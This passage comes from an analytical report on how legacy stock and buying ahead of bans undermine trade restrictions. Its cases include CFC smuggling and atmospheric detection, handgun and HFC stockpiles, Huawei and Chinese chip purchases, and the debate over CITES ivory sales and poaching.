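This method has the same weakness as estimating the gas left in old equipment by subtracting emissions from production. If companies had drawn 7,000 tonnes from their stockpiles in 1995, the illegal trade would have been 6,000 tonnes instead of 8,000. Companies had good reason to stockpile before the deadline and little reason to tell competitors how much they had.

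Some of the other differences between the estimates are easier to explain. Gas that went from Russia through Europe to Florida could appear in both the European and American estimates, so adding them may count it twice. Dollar values also depend on the price. Down To Earth valued the American trade at $300 million in one passage and $500 million in another. At the black-market prices of the time, 20 million pounds of CFCs would have been worth between $260 million and $400 million.

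By October 1996, CFC-12 cost about twelve times as much in the United States as before the phase-out, but only three or four times as much in Europe, where production had ended a year earlier. Duncan Brack, a researcher at a London think tank, took this as a sign of illegal supply in Europe. That is plausible, but the American tax would have caused part of the difference even without smuggling.

Seizures are a poor guide to the total amount smuggled. American officers had confiscated 1.5 million pounds by January 1997, about 7 per cent of what officials thought had crossed the border in 1996 alone. Governments reported 559 cases, totalling about 1,781 tonnes, to the treaty's secretariat for 2002 to early 2023. For the same period, the Environmental Investigation Agency found public reports of 638 seizures totalling 5,866 tonnes. Even this worldwide total for two decades is less than Dehon's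 estimate for Europe in 1996.

### What governments tried

From 1995, anyone who wanted to import more than 150 pounds of used CFCs into the United States had to send EPA a petition at least 15 working days before the ship left port. The petition had to name the seller and say where the gas came from, and describe its earlier use where possible. If officials did not object within 15 working days, the import could go ahead. A later rule, EPA (1998), required the petition and a letter of non-objection to travel with the shipment through customs.

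Officials could use these questions to check whether a seller's story was plausible, which a chemical test could not do. In 1995 the European Commission had licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. The claim should have looked doubtful, because Russian factories were still making new CFCs and nobody there had much reason to recover old gas. The Netherlands banned all CFC imports from January 1995 because inspectors could not reliably tell new gas from recycled gas.

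In 1997 the treaty's members agreed on a wider remedy, the Montreal Amendment, which required them to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed gas by January 2000. Officials in two countries could then compare their records, and customs officers could seize any shipment that had no licence. But by October 2001 only 63 countries had ratified the amendment, and licensing worked only where governments enforced it. Nepal set an import limit of 26 tonnes for 2001, yet Clark and Newman found that traders there already held bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes.

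Many of Nepal's CFC imports were going to India, where the import tax was 54 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in Nepal. Smugglers moved about 880 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals into India between early 1999 and March 2000, equal to about 12 per cent of Indian consumption. Nepal officially imported 420 tonnes in roughly the same period, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. The smuggled amount exceeds Nepal's official imports, which suggests that some of the gas entered India by other routes or that Nepal's records missed some imports.

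Tax enforcement gave American investigators another way to pursue smugglers. The Florida distributor faced a possible bill of over $31 million for unpaid CFC tax, on top of its fine. EPA also warned dealers that they could lose illegal gas even if they had bought it from a reputable wholesaler, which gave them a reason to ask where it came from.

By 2001, Clark and Newman saw signs that smuggling had declined in the United States and the EU but was growing in developing countries after the 1999 freeze. Their evidence came from seizures and informants, so it shows the direction of change more reliably than its size. It is also hard to tell which remedy worked, because American prosecutions, import petitions and licensing all came within a few years of one another. The EU then banned most sales and uses of CFCs, which made any tank on sale suspicious.

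Demand for CFCs to service old equipment was also falling. American carmakers had stopped using CFC-12 by about 1994. If those cars disappeared at the rates Jacobsen and van Benthem found, fewer than a third of the newest ones were still on the road by 2013. But some old equipment was exported from rich countries and stayed in use. Down To Earth reported that traders were shipping second-hand CFC refrigerators from Europe to Zambia, where they would need refills for years.

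Supply fell too. China's annual CFC output had risen from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, and Chinese factories had replaced Russian ones as the main source of smuggled gas. With money from the treaty's fund, China agreed to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years early.

### The replacements

Smuggling started again when governments restricted the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to the ozone layer, and in 2007 the treaty's members agreed to stop producing and consuming them by 2020 in rich countries and by 2030 in developing ones. This time they made an exception for old equipment, and a rich country may still produce or consume up to 0.5 per cent of its original amount each year to service it. In 2010 an American court found the Kroy Corporation guilty of illegally importing 418 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth almost $4 million.

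Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The EU began to limit them through quotas in 2015. Prices reached 6 to 13 times their earlier level as it prepared to cut supply by 37 per cent in 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that illegal trade in the EU equalled 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade in 2021. In 2022 Spanish and European investigators arrested 27 people and seized 111 tonnes of refrigerants worth €11 million.

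Governments have learned from the CFC years. The United States set up a task force on illegal HFCs in 2021, before its supply cuts had gone far, and began work on a database to track the gas from importer to buyer. An EPA rule of March 2020 had already restricted the sale of ozone-depleting chemicals that the seller knows were imported illegally. The EU tightened its HFC rules in 2024, but it is too early to know whether its members will enforce them.

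### Evidence from the air

Smuggling records cannot reveal gas that never crosses a border. Air measurements can, because nearly all CFCs escape eventually and they break down slowly. Lickley and colleagues, in their 2020 study, calculated emissions from the change in concentration between one year and the next:

emissions = A × (next year's concentration − this year's concentration × e^(−1/L))

Here L is the gas's average lifetime in the atmosphere in years, and A converts concentrations into tonnes. Suppose the air contains 1,000 units of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years. With no emissions, about 980 units would remain a year later. If the stations measure 990, people must have released about 10. If the lifetime were 60 years instead, about 983.5 would have remained, so the same measurement would imply emissions of only about 6.5.

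The harder step is to work out how much came from old equipment. The researchers modelled emissions as

emissions = leak rate × gas in old equipment + immediate losses from new production

If production has stopped, all emissions come from existing equipment and foam, and they should shrink each year as these empty. For example, foam that holds 1,000 tonnes and leaks 3 per cent a year releases 30 tonnes in the first year, about 29 in the second and about 28 in the third. If measured emissions rise to 40 tonnes instead, either the leak rate has risen or someone is making new gas.

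In May 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, than expected, and that emissions had risen by about 10,000 tonnes a year after 2012. Even after allowing for uncertainty in leak rates and past production, Lickley and colleagues found that old foam and equipment could explain emissions up to 2012 but not the later rise.

The measurements pointed to East Asia, and the Environmental Investigation Agency then interviewed 21 Chinese foam companies, 18 of which confirmed using CFC-11. China then began a nationwide crackdown, and world emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020, give or take 10,000. This fall is strong evidence that new production had caused most of the rise, because enforcement against factories would not have stopped old foam from leaking.

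These companies were making new foam, so the exemption for old equipment did not cause the problem. But old stock made the illegal production harder to detect. Nobody knew exactly how much CFC-11 remained in buildings and refrigerators, so a modest amount of illegal production could be mistaken for leakage.

Illegal production also added to the stock of CFC-11. Lickley and colleagues assumed that about a fifth of the illegal gas escaped at once and the rest stayed in the foam, so an extra 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year implied about 50,000 tonnes of production a year. They estimated that illegal production had left about 140,000 more tonnes in foam and equipment, which will leak for decades.

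The method is less certain for other gases, because the result can depend on how long they are assumed to last in the atmosphere. The 2020 study concluded that old equipment, such as refrigerators and cars, could explain emissions of CFC-12, the main refrigerant. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimated the gases' lifetimes along with the other unknowns and found that they were probably shorter than scientists had assumed. This raised the estimates of emissions and left about 18,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year between 2014 and 2016 unexplained, possibly from new emissions.

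New emissions may be legal, because factories can still use CFCs as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, and some of it leaks. The 2020 study found that emissions of CFC-113 were about 7,300 tonnes a year, ten times what feedstock use should have released at the usual assumption of 0.5 per cent. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* summarises a newer study, which projects that feedstock-related emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals will be 3.6 per cent of the amount produced. At that rate, the 131,000 tonnes of CFC-113 that factories reported using in 2014 would release about 4,700 tonnes, nearly two-thirds of the measured emissions.

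All of this depends on keeping the monitoring stations open. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, September 2026) reports that the latest Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, but that the World Meteorological Organization fears losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

### Whether to destroy the old stock

The treaty does not forbid leaks from old equipment or require anyone to destroy the gas inside it. Lickley and colleagues calculated how much sooner ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica would return to their 1980 level if the CFCs in old equipment had been destroyed. The return would come in 2080 if the equipment keeps leaking, in 2074 if all the CFCs in it had been destroyed in 2020, and in 2067 if they had been destroyed in 2000. They also estimated that the gas remaining in 2020 would have the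 same warming effect as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody could recover all of it. Much of the CFC-11 is in foam that still saves energy by insulating walls and appliances, so removing it early could do the climate more harm than good. They suggest burying discarded foam carefully so that soil microbes can break down some of the gas, since shredding the foam releases it. Refrigerant in a scrapped air conditioner is a better target for recovery because a technician can pump it into a cylinder.

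Welch argues that destroying stocks of HFCs would help prevent illegal trade, and it would leave less old gas that sellers could claim as the source of what they sell. But if a government destroys recycled gas while owners of old equipment still need it for refills, the price rises and smugglers have more to gain. It would be safer to help owners replace the equipment first, or to wait until most of it is out of use, although more of the gas will have escaped by then.

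In 1995, EPA proposed giving companies credits for destroying old CFCs. For every 100 tonnes it destroyed, a company could make or import 85 tonnes of new CFCs. Six of the nine comments on the plan opposed it on the grounds that it would prolong production after the deadline. Four of those six came from industry. EPA then limited the credits to the few users the government had nominated for essential-use exemptions.

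## Trade figures: buying ahead of a restriction

European dealers stocked up on CFCs before production ended, and American gun makers more than doubled their output of assault weapons in the year of the 1994 ban.

Even an uncertain warning can set off this kind of buying. Suppose a part costs $100 today and would cost $300 under a ban, and a factory owner thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a ban next year. The expected price next year is $150 (a quarter of $300 plus three-quarters of $100). If interest and storage add $10, buying now costs only $110, so the owner buys now. Goods that spoil or go out of date quickly cost more to hold, so people will probably stockpile less of them.

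If the rule exempts whatever people already own, the extra purchases become legacy stock:

extra stock = normal sales per day × (surge multiple − 1) × days of warning

The surge multiple is average sales during the warning period divided by normal sales. Dividing the extra stock by normal daily sales gives the number of days the rush delays the rule's effect on the total.

### Canadian handguns

On 30 May 2022 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a freeze on handgun sales. Existing owners could keep using their handguns but could not transfer them to other people or buy more, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024). The national police, the RCMP, approve every handgun transfer and so have daily figures, which they gave to TheGunBlog.ca, a gun owners' site that opposed the freeze. Applications averaged 307 a day before the announcement and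 1,756 a day over the next 51 days, a surge multiple of about 5.7.

307 × (5.72 − 1) × 51 ≈ 74,000 extra handguns

That is about eight months of normal sales. The figure is an upper limit, because the police also count applications for used guns, and a gun that changed hands twice appears twice. About 29,000 of the applications were for first-time purchases, so the rush included new buyers as well as existing owners.

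Ordinary growth cannot explain a jump of this size. In December 2015, after an earlier election had alarmed gun owners, Canadians registered 7,600 handguns, or 245 a day, according to Global News' *After the 2015 federal election, Canadian handgun sales broke records*. Daily sales grew by roughly a quarter over the next six-plus years, then increased almost sixfold within days.

The rush slowed when shops ran out of handguns, which dealers could not quickly restock because nearly all of Canada's handguns are imported. Applications peaked at 7,277 on 2 June. At one Saskatoon shop, sales only about doubled before the freeze, according to CTV News' *Handgun sales at Saskatoon gun shop shot up before ban*. Applying the early multiple to all 144 days until the freeze began on 21 October would give 209,000 extra guns, probably far too many.

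Sales to most individuals then became illegal, so we cannot tell from the collapse in those sales how many buyers had merely bought earlier than they otherwise would have. Estimating that number requires a market that stays at least partly open.

### Refrigerants in the European Union

The EU's limits on HFCs, which succeeded CFCs as refrigerants, gave companies a reason to buy early. From January 2015 companies needed a quota to sell HFCs in bulk, but gas they had already put on the market was permanently exempt. According to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015), companies imported 122,781 tonnes in 2014, about 58,000 tonnes (just over 90 per cent) more than in 2013.

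Import figures overstate the addition to European stocks, because EU factories made less gas that year and exporters shipped more abroad. The amount placed on the European market, measured by its warming effect, rose by 61 per cent from 2013, an increase equal to about seven months of sales at that year's rate. Sales had been falling since 2010, so growing demand is unlikely to explain the increase.

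Stockpiling may not account for all of the increase. The agency also suggests that publicity about the new quotas alerted some importers to a reporting duty they had missed. Their gas would look like an increase even if they had imported the same amount in 2013. EFCTC (2016), a group of European producers, called the talk of large stockpiles "considerable speculation" and wanted officials to check the data.

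The following year's figures support the stockpiling explanation. Bulk imports of fluorinated gases, most of them HFCs, fell by about 40 per cent in 2015, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2015* (2016). Newly discovered importers would have kept reporting, so they cannot explain the fall. But imports were about 8 per cent higher than in 2013. If companies had only moved purchases from 2015 to 2014, imports should have dropped below the 2013 level while they used up their stocks. Companies may have been keeping the gas for later, deeper cuts.

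Companies also sold 8 per cent less than the overall limit in 2015 and 4 per cent less in 2016, the European Environment Agency later reported, so the limit would not have pushed up prices much. The International Institute of Refrigeration's note *EU* gives the stockpile as the likely reason that refrigerant prices had not risen as experts predicted. Prices rose steeply later, ahead of the 2018 cut.

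### Huawei's components

The United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in stages, starting in May 2019. A year later it extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's own chip designs, stopped taking new orders from Huawei on 15 May 2020 but could ship existing ones during a grace period (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). In August the US government widened the rules again, and the remaining sales had to stop by mid-September.

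Taiwan's exports in August 2020 were 8.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, while economists had forecast a rise of 1.6 per cent. The difference is about $1.9 billion. Taiwan's finance ministry estimated Huawei's rush to buy before the restriction at $1.5 billion to $2 billion, according to Gulf Today's *Taiwan exports rise 8.3 per cent to hit $31.17 billion in August* (2020). The difference falls within that range, but it would exclude any part of the rush that economists had already included in their forecast.

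An official then warned that exports might shrink in October without Huawei (Hsu 2020, *Exports increase 9.4 percent annually*). They kept growing (CENS, *Oct. Export Data Continues Positive Growth Trend*). TSMC's accounts help explain why. China's share of its revenue fell from 22 per cent in the last quarter of 2019 to 6 per cent a year later (Zhu 2021), or from about NT$70 billion to NT$22 billion. But North American customers bought more, and total revenue rose by 14 per cent. A country's total exports may therefore not show that one buyer's rush has ended.

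Huawei's accounts are a better guide to what it kept. The table uses figures from its *2019 Annual Report*, *2020 Annual Report* and *2021 Annual Report*. The last column is raw materials, which include all components, divided by Huawei's average daily cost of goods sold.

| End of year | Raw materials (billion yuan) | Cost of goods sold in the year (billion yuan) | Days of cost in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
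| 2018 | 35.4 | 375.6 | 34 |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 456.6 | 47 |
| 2020 | 89.2 | 460.0 | 71 |
| 2021 | 91.6 | 250.9 | 133 |

If Huawei's raw materials had grown only as fast as its costs after 2018, it would have held about 43 billion yuan of them at the end of 2020. It actually held about 46 billion yuan ($7 billion) more, which is a rough measure of the stockpile. The jump in 2021 came from a fall in sales, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor phone brand. Its stock barely changed that year.

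These figures can also be used to check rumours about Huawei's chip purchases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down* relayed reports that Huawei had stockpiled three months' to a year's worth of chips in 2018. A year's worth would fit into 34 days of total costs only if chips made up less than a tenth of those costs. That seems low for a maker of phones and network equipment, though Huawei may have counted some chips under other headings or left them with suppliers.

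The stockpile worked for Huawei's base station business. TSMC delivered more than 2 million chips for 5G base stations before the deadline, enough to last at least through 2021, according to CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020), which cites a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. Even TSMC, which could see the orders, could not easily tell stockpiling from growth in demand. The orders were so large that its executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G.

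The rush to buy ahead cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5 per cent to $5.4 billion in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Huawei also wrote down 11.3 billion yuan of inventory that year, up from 3.8 billion in 2019, explaining that the restrictions might prevent it from using some of its materials in production. Stockpiled screens, for example, are worth little to a phone maker that has run out of processors.

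### Chipmaking machines

China's purchases of chipmaking equipment are harder to interpret because they were growing long before export controls began. The United States restricted sales of advanced machines in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, announced its own limits in June 2023 and applied them from January 2024.

In December 2023 China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. That was almost 1,000 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2024). But these machines are few and very expensive, so a handful of deliveries can greatly change a month's figure. In January and February 2024 China bought 32 of them. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reported that this was 256 per cent more than a year earlier but 45 per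 cent less than in the previous quarter. If the latter figure compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17 per cent.

Totals for all chipmaking equipment are steadier. In the first seven months of the year, China imported $21.6 billion of it in 2022, $18 billion in 2023 and $25.9 billion in 2024, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*. The 2024 figure is 44 per cent higher than the 2023 figure, which is the comparison news reports usually gave, but only 20 per cent higher than the 2022 figure.

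Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions* adds that imports in 2023 totalled almost $40 billion, 14 per cent more than in 2022. Together, the figures imply about $2.6 billion a month up to July 2023 and $4.4 billion a month from August to December. The 2022 average was about $2.9 billion a month, so purchases in those five months exceeded the 2022 rate by about $7.4 billion in total. Monthly imports then fell to $3.7 billion in early 2024, still well above the 2022 average.

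Some of that $7.4 billion was probably ordinary growth. China had been subsidising its chip industry heavily for years, and *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales had grown faster in China than elsewhere every year since 2016. CSIS still considers buying ahead of future controls the most likely reason for the strong sales. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese buyers would probably cut back because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed.

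Idle machines are better evidence of stockpiling than import values are, because a company that is only expanding has no reason to leave them in crates. Executives also have little to gain from telling investors to expect lower sales.

The predicted fall had not happened by the end of that year. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to a US congressional investigation reported by the Taipei Times (2025). Much of this was lawful because the rules covered only certain machines or buyers. The US government had also said it would update its controls every year, so buyers always had another restriction to get ahead of. This may have kept sales high after each deadline.

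### AI chips and their memory

Orders for AI chips are a poor measure of the stock buyers obtain. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, of which only $1 billion were due that year. The orders included about 100,000 A800 accelerators, which Nvidia had made to comply with the first US controls. In October the US government restricted the A800 as well, so Nvidia needed a licence to ship any it had not yet delivered.

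The same thing happened with the H20, Nvidia's next model for China. The Information reported at least $16 billion of orders in the first three months of 2025. The US government began requiring export licences in April, and Nvidia said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Fear of a ban was only one motive, because part of the demand came from companies that wanted to run models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which had become popular that January.

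Buyers had more time to obtain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. A US plan to restrict it leaked in August 2024, and the restriction took effect in December. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes an analysis that concluded Huawei had "ample time" to build a lawful stock. According to SamMobile's (2025) summary of a Bloomberg report, Chinese companies' stocks were running out by October 2025. Unlike a stockpiled handgun, stockpiled memory can be used to make new accelerators after the restriction starts, so using it up adds to the number of finished chips.

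China's overall chip imports are weak evidence of buying ahead of restrictions. They rose by 10.4 per cent in 2024 to $385 billion, which the South China Morning Post linked to stockpiling. But they had fallen by 15.4 per cent in 2023, and the 2024 total was still about 7 per cent lower than in 2022, so much of the increase may have been a recovery.

### Ways to limit the rush

A government can shorten the time buyers have to stock up before a restriction takes effect. Canada's ministers acted on handguns before Parliament passed their bill. In August 2022, after local media reported soaring sales, the foreign minister said she would refuse import permits, according to the Sun Journal. The freeze itself began by regulation that October. The bill became law almost 14 months later, on 15 December 2023, according to the RCMP's *2023 Commissioner of Firearms Report*. If the government had stopped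 imports on the day of Trudeau's announcement, dealers could have sold only the guns already in the country.

Rules that take effect immediately leave less time to find mistakes, and they can leave companies unable to sell goods they made in good faith. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply commitments after the April 2025 decision.

Another option is to set the cut-off date at the announcement, even if the rule starts later. The Huawei rule of May 2020 worked roughly this way for chips of Huawei's own design, since TSMC could finish old orders but not accept new ones. This gives suppliers time to wind down without letting customers order more. The rule failed to stop the base-station stockpile because TSMC had been expanding production of those chips since late 2019. This approach also depends on reliable order dates, which a chip factory has but a private seller of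 gun magazines does not. If legislators later reject the proposal, buyers will have held back unnecessarily.

Purchase quotas limit the surge multiple rather than the length of the warning. If Canada had capped handgun sales at 20 per cent above normal, the formula gives about 3,100 extra guns over the 51 days instead of 74,000. The police already approved each transfer, so they could have enforced a cap. Where officials do not see individual sales, they can limit production and imports, as the Montreal Protocol did with its early freeze on CFC consumption. Quotas tend to favour established companies, though. The EU promised newcomers only small HFC quotas, and the European Environment Agency lists this among the newcomers' reasons for importing as much as possible in 2014.

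Governments can also levy a floor-stock tax on the goods people hold when a rule starts. Each time the American tax on CFCs rose, for example, dealers owed the difference on gas already in their warehouses. A dealer with 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 on 1 January 1996, when the rate went up by 45 cents a pound, owed $4,500 and gained nothing by buying before the increase.

The dealer could still profit from scarcity. CFC-12 sold for about $8 a pound in 1995, including tax, and for at least $13 on the black market after the phase-out. The 45 cents took back less than a tenth of that difference. To remove the incentive entirely, the tax would have to equal the expected price rise minus the cost of storage, and officials would have to guess that amount in advance. Such a tax also requires holders to declare their stock honestly. Congress exempted small holdings so the tax authorities could concentrate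 on businesses with large amounts of gas.

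## Natural experiments and carbon dating: old ivory under CITES

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, controls international trade in wild animals and plants and leaves domestic sales to national law. Its members allow commercial trade in species listed in Appendix II with permits, and mostly ban it for those in Appendix I. In October 1989 they voted 76 to 11 to move the African elephant to Appendix I, according to *Rhino horns go up in flames*, a 1990 magazine article. The ban on international ivory sales took effect in January 1990.

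CITES exempts pre-convention specimens, which are those acquired before the treaty applied to their species. For African elephant ivory, the usual cut-off date is 26 February 1976. Owners can trade older ivory abroad with a government certificate, unless national law is stricter. But countries have disagreed about the date. Singapore joined CITES in November 1986 and claimed that all the ivory it had acquired before then was exempt, which implied a cut-off more than ten years later than the usual one.

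Permission to sell old ivory is of little use without buyers. Hong Kong had 474 tonnes when the ban began. Britain, which then governed Hong Kong, used a treaty reservation to keep its trade legal for six months. Dealers exported only about 6 tonnes in that time, according to FCO's *Hong Kong and the ivory trade* (1990), a British government file. The main foreign markets had already closed. A few months earlier, officials had estimated the stock at 670 tonnes and valued it at some £85 million (*Conservation of the African Elephant*).

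### The registration of 1986

Before the ban, CITES had tried to deal with old stock by making it legal. From 1986, African countries had to set yearly export quotas and mark each exported tusk with a unique number. Countries without African elephants had one chance to register the tusks they already held, by 1 December 1986, much like the 1968 amnesty for American machine guns.

CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987) lists about 654 tonnes of registered ivory, including 270.5 tonnes in Singapore, 178.5 in Hong Kong and 89.5 in Burundi. All of the ivory in Burundi and most of the ivory in Singapore had left its countries of origin illegally. At two tusks per elephant, the stocks in Burundi and Singapore came from about 37,000 animals.

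CITES officials gave two reasons for accepting this ivory. Neither Burundi nor Singapore had previously banned imports without papers, so their governments had no legal grounds to confiscate it. Members also feared that countries left out of the system would keep passing off new ivory as "old stock" indefinitely. Delegates knew that some of the registered ivory would be illegal, but most did not realise how much.

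Registration made this ivory much easier to sell. Traders had built up at least 400 to 500 tonnes of it in places such as Burundi and Singapore since Japan tightened its import rules in 1985. A consultant to CITES called these stocks "frozen assets", worth over $50 million at about $100 a kilogram. At that price, Singapore's registered ivory was worth $27 million and Burundi's $9 million. The owners gained less than these amounts from registration, because smugglers would have paid something for the tusks anyway.

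Traders also moved ivory to wherever they could register it. Macau declared only 22 tonnes, although a CITES officer had seen several times as much there earlier in 1986. Macau's authorities suggested that much of the rest had gone to Singapore or to local carvers. At least 100 tonnes of Singapore's declared stock had recently arrived from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai.

Numbering tusks helped officials catch some fraud. In late 1986 a computer check showed that a Hong Kong trader was reusing tusk numbers from an earlier permit, and the authorities cancelled the new permits. But at least 300 tonnes of ivory left Africa illegally that year, compared with 188.5 tonnes exported under quota.

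The amnesty also failed to end smuggling through Burundi. Its dealers shipped the registered tusks to Belgium in late 1986, and around the same time another 26 tonnes went to Singapore without CITES papers. CITES reported that a later mission found that illegal trade had continued on a large scale and large stocks remained in the country. Burundi banned the trade in November 1987, but a later count found 86 tonnes there, almost as much as its dealers had registered and sold in 1986.

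### The arguments over one-off sales

Southern African governments kept collecting tusks after the 1989 ban, mostly from elephants that had died naturally or been killed by officials to control numbers. Supporters of one-off sales argue that legal ivory would meet some of the demand and lower the price, making poaching less profitable. They say the money could also fund conservation and reward countries that have protected their elephants. Opponents expect a legal sale to make ivory respectable again, attract new buyers, and help smugglers pass off poached tusks as legal.

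Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, combined these effects in one formula. In simpler notation, it is

change in illegal supply = Q × [b × d − s × (1 − a)] ÷ (s + d)

Here *Q* is the amount sold legally, in tonnes. When the price rises by a dollar, smugglers supply *s* more tonnes and buyers want *d* fewer. Each tonne sold legally creates *a* tonnes of new demand for illegal ivory. It also gives smugglers cover, which leads them to offer *b* more tonnes at the same price.

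Suppose governments sell 100 tonnes and *s* equals *d*. If the sale creates no new demand or cover, illegal supply falls by only 50 tonnes, because the lower price attracts more buyers. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, illegal supply rises by 20 tonnes. Researchers cannot tell from prices alone whether illegal supply rose or fell, because new demand raises the price while easier smuggling lowers it.

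### The sales of 1999 and 2008

The first sale was to Japan in 1999, with quotas of 25.3 tonnes for Botswana, 13.8 for Namibia and 20 for Zimbabwe, according to India Environment Portal's *Pressure tactics*. Nobody had been recording poaching consistently beforehand, so the sale's effect is unknown. CITES then set up a programme called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), partly to measure the effect of any later sale.

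In October and November 2008 the same three countries and South Africa auctioned 107 tonnes. China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45. The buyers wanted different sizes of tusk and, according to a journalist whom Hsiang and Sekar cite, colluded by each bidding on only one size. This kept prices low and left less money for conservation.

China required a photo identity card for any ivory carving larger than a trinket. The same journalist found that dealers kept the cards when they sold carvings and reused them for similar pieces made from smuggled ivory. The photographs were tiny and many carvings looked alike, so the cards became valuable in themselves and dealers traded them.

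### Did poaching jump in 2008?

Poachers leave carcasses behind, which makes illegal ivory production easier to observe than most black markets. At each MIKE site, field staff record the elephant carcasses they find and judge how each animal died. They then calculate the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE:

PIKE = illegally killed carcasses ÷ all carcasses

Staff who search twice as hard should find about twice as many carcasses of both kinds, so PIKE is less sensitive to search effort than a simple count.

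Hsiang and Sekar used 562 yearly figures from 77 sites in 38 countries, covering 2003 to 2013. They adjusted for lasting differences between sites and looked for a sudden change in 2008, the year CITES approved China as a buyer. Average PIKE was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from then on. After allowing for trends, they estimated an immediate jump of 0.13.

To convert this into a change in killing, they started with the average site in 2007, which had about 13.6 carcasses from natural or lawful deaths. A PIKE of 0.34 implies 7.0 illegal kills at such a site. A PIKE of 0.47, with the 2008 average of 13.1 other deaths, implies 11.6 illegal kills, an increase of about 66 per cent.

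Seizures within African countries also rose, from 4.8 per country per year to 8.4 starting in 2009. The delay makes sense because tusks take months to reach a port. The estimated jump in PIKE stayed between 0.12 and 0.16 under several assumptions about trends. With only two or three years of data on each side of the sale, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant.

In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), CITES's own advisers rejected the finding. (ETIS is the treaty's database of ivory seizures.) They argued that poaching had risen steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a brief dip in 2009, and that the study had given too much weight to sites with few carcasses. Suppose one site has 3 carcasses and another has 100, of which 40 are illegal kills. If two of the 3 carcasses at the small site are illegal kills instead of one, average PIKE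 across the two sites rises from 0.37 to 0.53, but PIKE for all the carcasses pooled together rises only from 0.40 to 0.41.

Pooling can also mislead. In 2009 a drought killed so many elephants at two Kenyan sites that pooled PIKE fell, even though poachers may have killed at least as many as before.

Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, divided the sites by size and found the jump only at the small ones. Seven large sites accounted for 51.5 per cent of illegally killed carcasses in the data. The jump also became statistically insignificant when they reclassified seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses from 2008 as legal deaths. Such classification errors are plausible because a new grant may have improved field staff training around that time, leading staff to identify more poached animals.

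Their other objection was that 4,873 records of raw ivory prices showed no marked change in 2008 in either Africa or China. They argued that poachers at small sites would have killed more elephants only if they were paid more. Under Hsiang and Sekar's formula, prices could have stayed flat if extra demand and easier smuggling cancelled each other out. But that requires the two effects to be about the right size, so the price data still count somewhat against a large effect.

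In their reply, *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, Hsiang and Sekar gave more weight to sites that had more carcasses on average. The estimated jump was 0.128, almost the same as before. Their critics had weighted sites by each year's count, but Hsiang and Sekar avoided this because it gives extra weight to years of heavy poaching. A later version of their paper reports similar jumps at small and large sites.

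The advisers had also suggested several other causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and a nine-year moratorium on further sales. Hsiang and Sekar answered that:

- Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds did not jump in 2008, as they might have if investors had been looking for safe places to put their money.
- Shipping costs were unusually high in 2008 and fell only in 2009.
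- CITES had agreed on the moratorium in 2007, a year too early.
- The limited data on rhino, tiger and leopard poaching showed no similar jump that year.

The timing also fits the study's explanation poorly. CITES approved China in July 2008, but the study had only yearly data. If poaching did not change until July, PIKE must have been about 0.60 in the second half of the year to raise the yearly figure from 0.34 to 0.47. It would then have had to fall, because the average from 2008 to 2013 was only 0.50. Poachers might have acted earlier, since CITES officials had reported favourably on China after a visit in March, but the study's method relies on the decision being a surprise.

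Both sides agree that poaching was higher in the years after the sale, and neither found the lasting fall that supporters had predicted. Hsiang and Sekar never claimed that the sale was the only cause. The sale may well have contributed, but the evidence that it caused a sudden jump is weak, because the same carcass records show a jump under some reasonable methods and not under others.

### How to date a tusk

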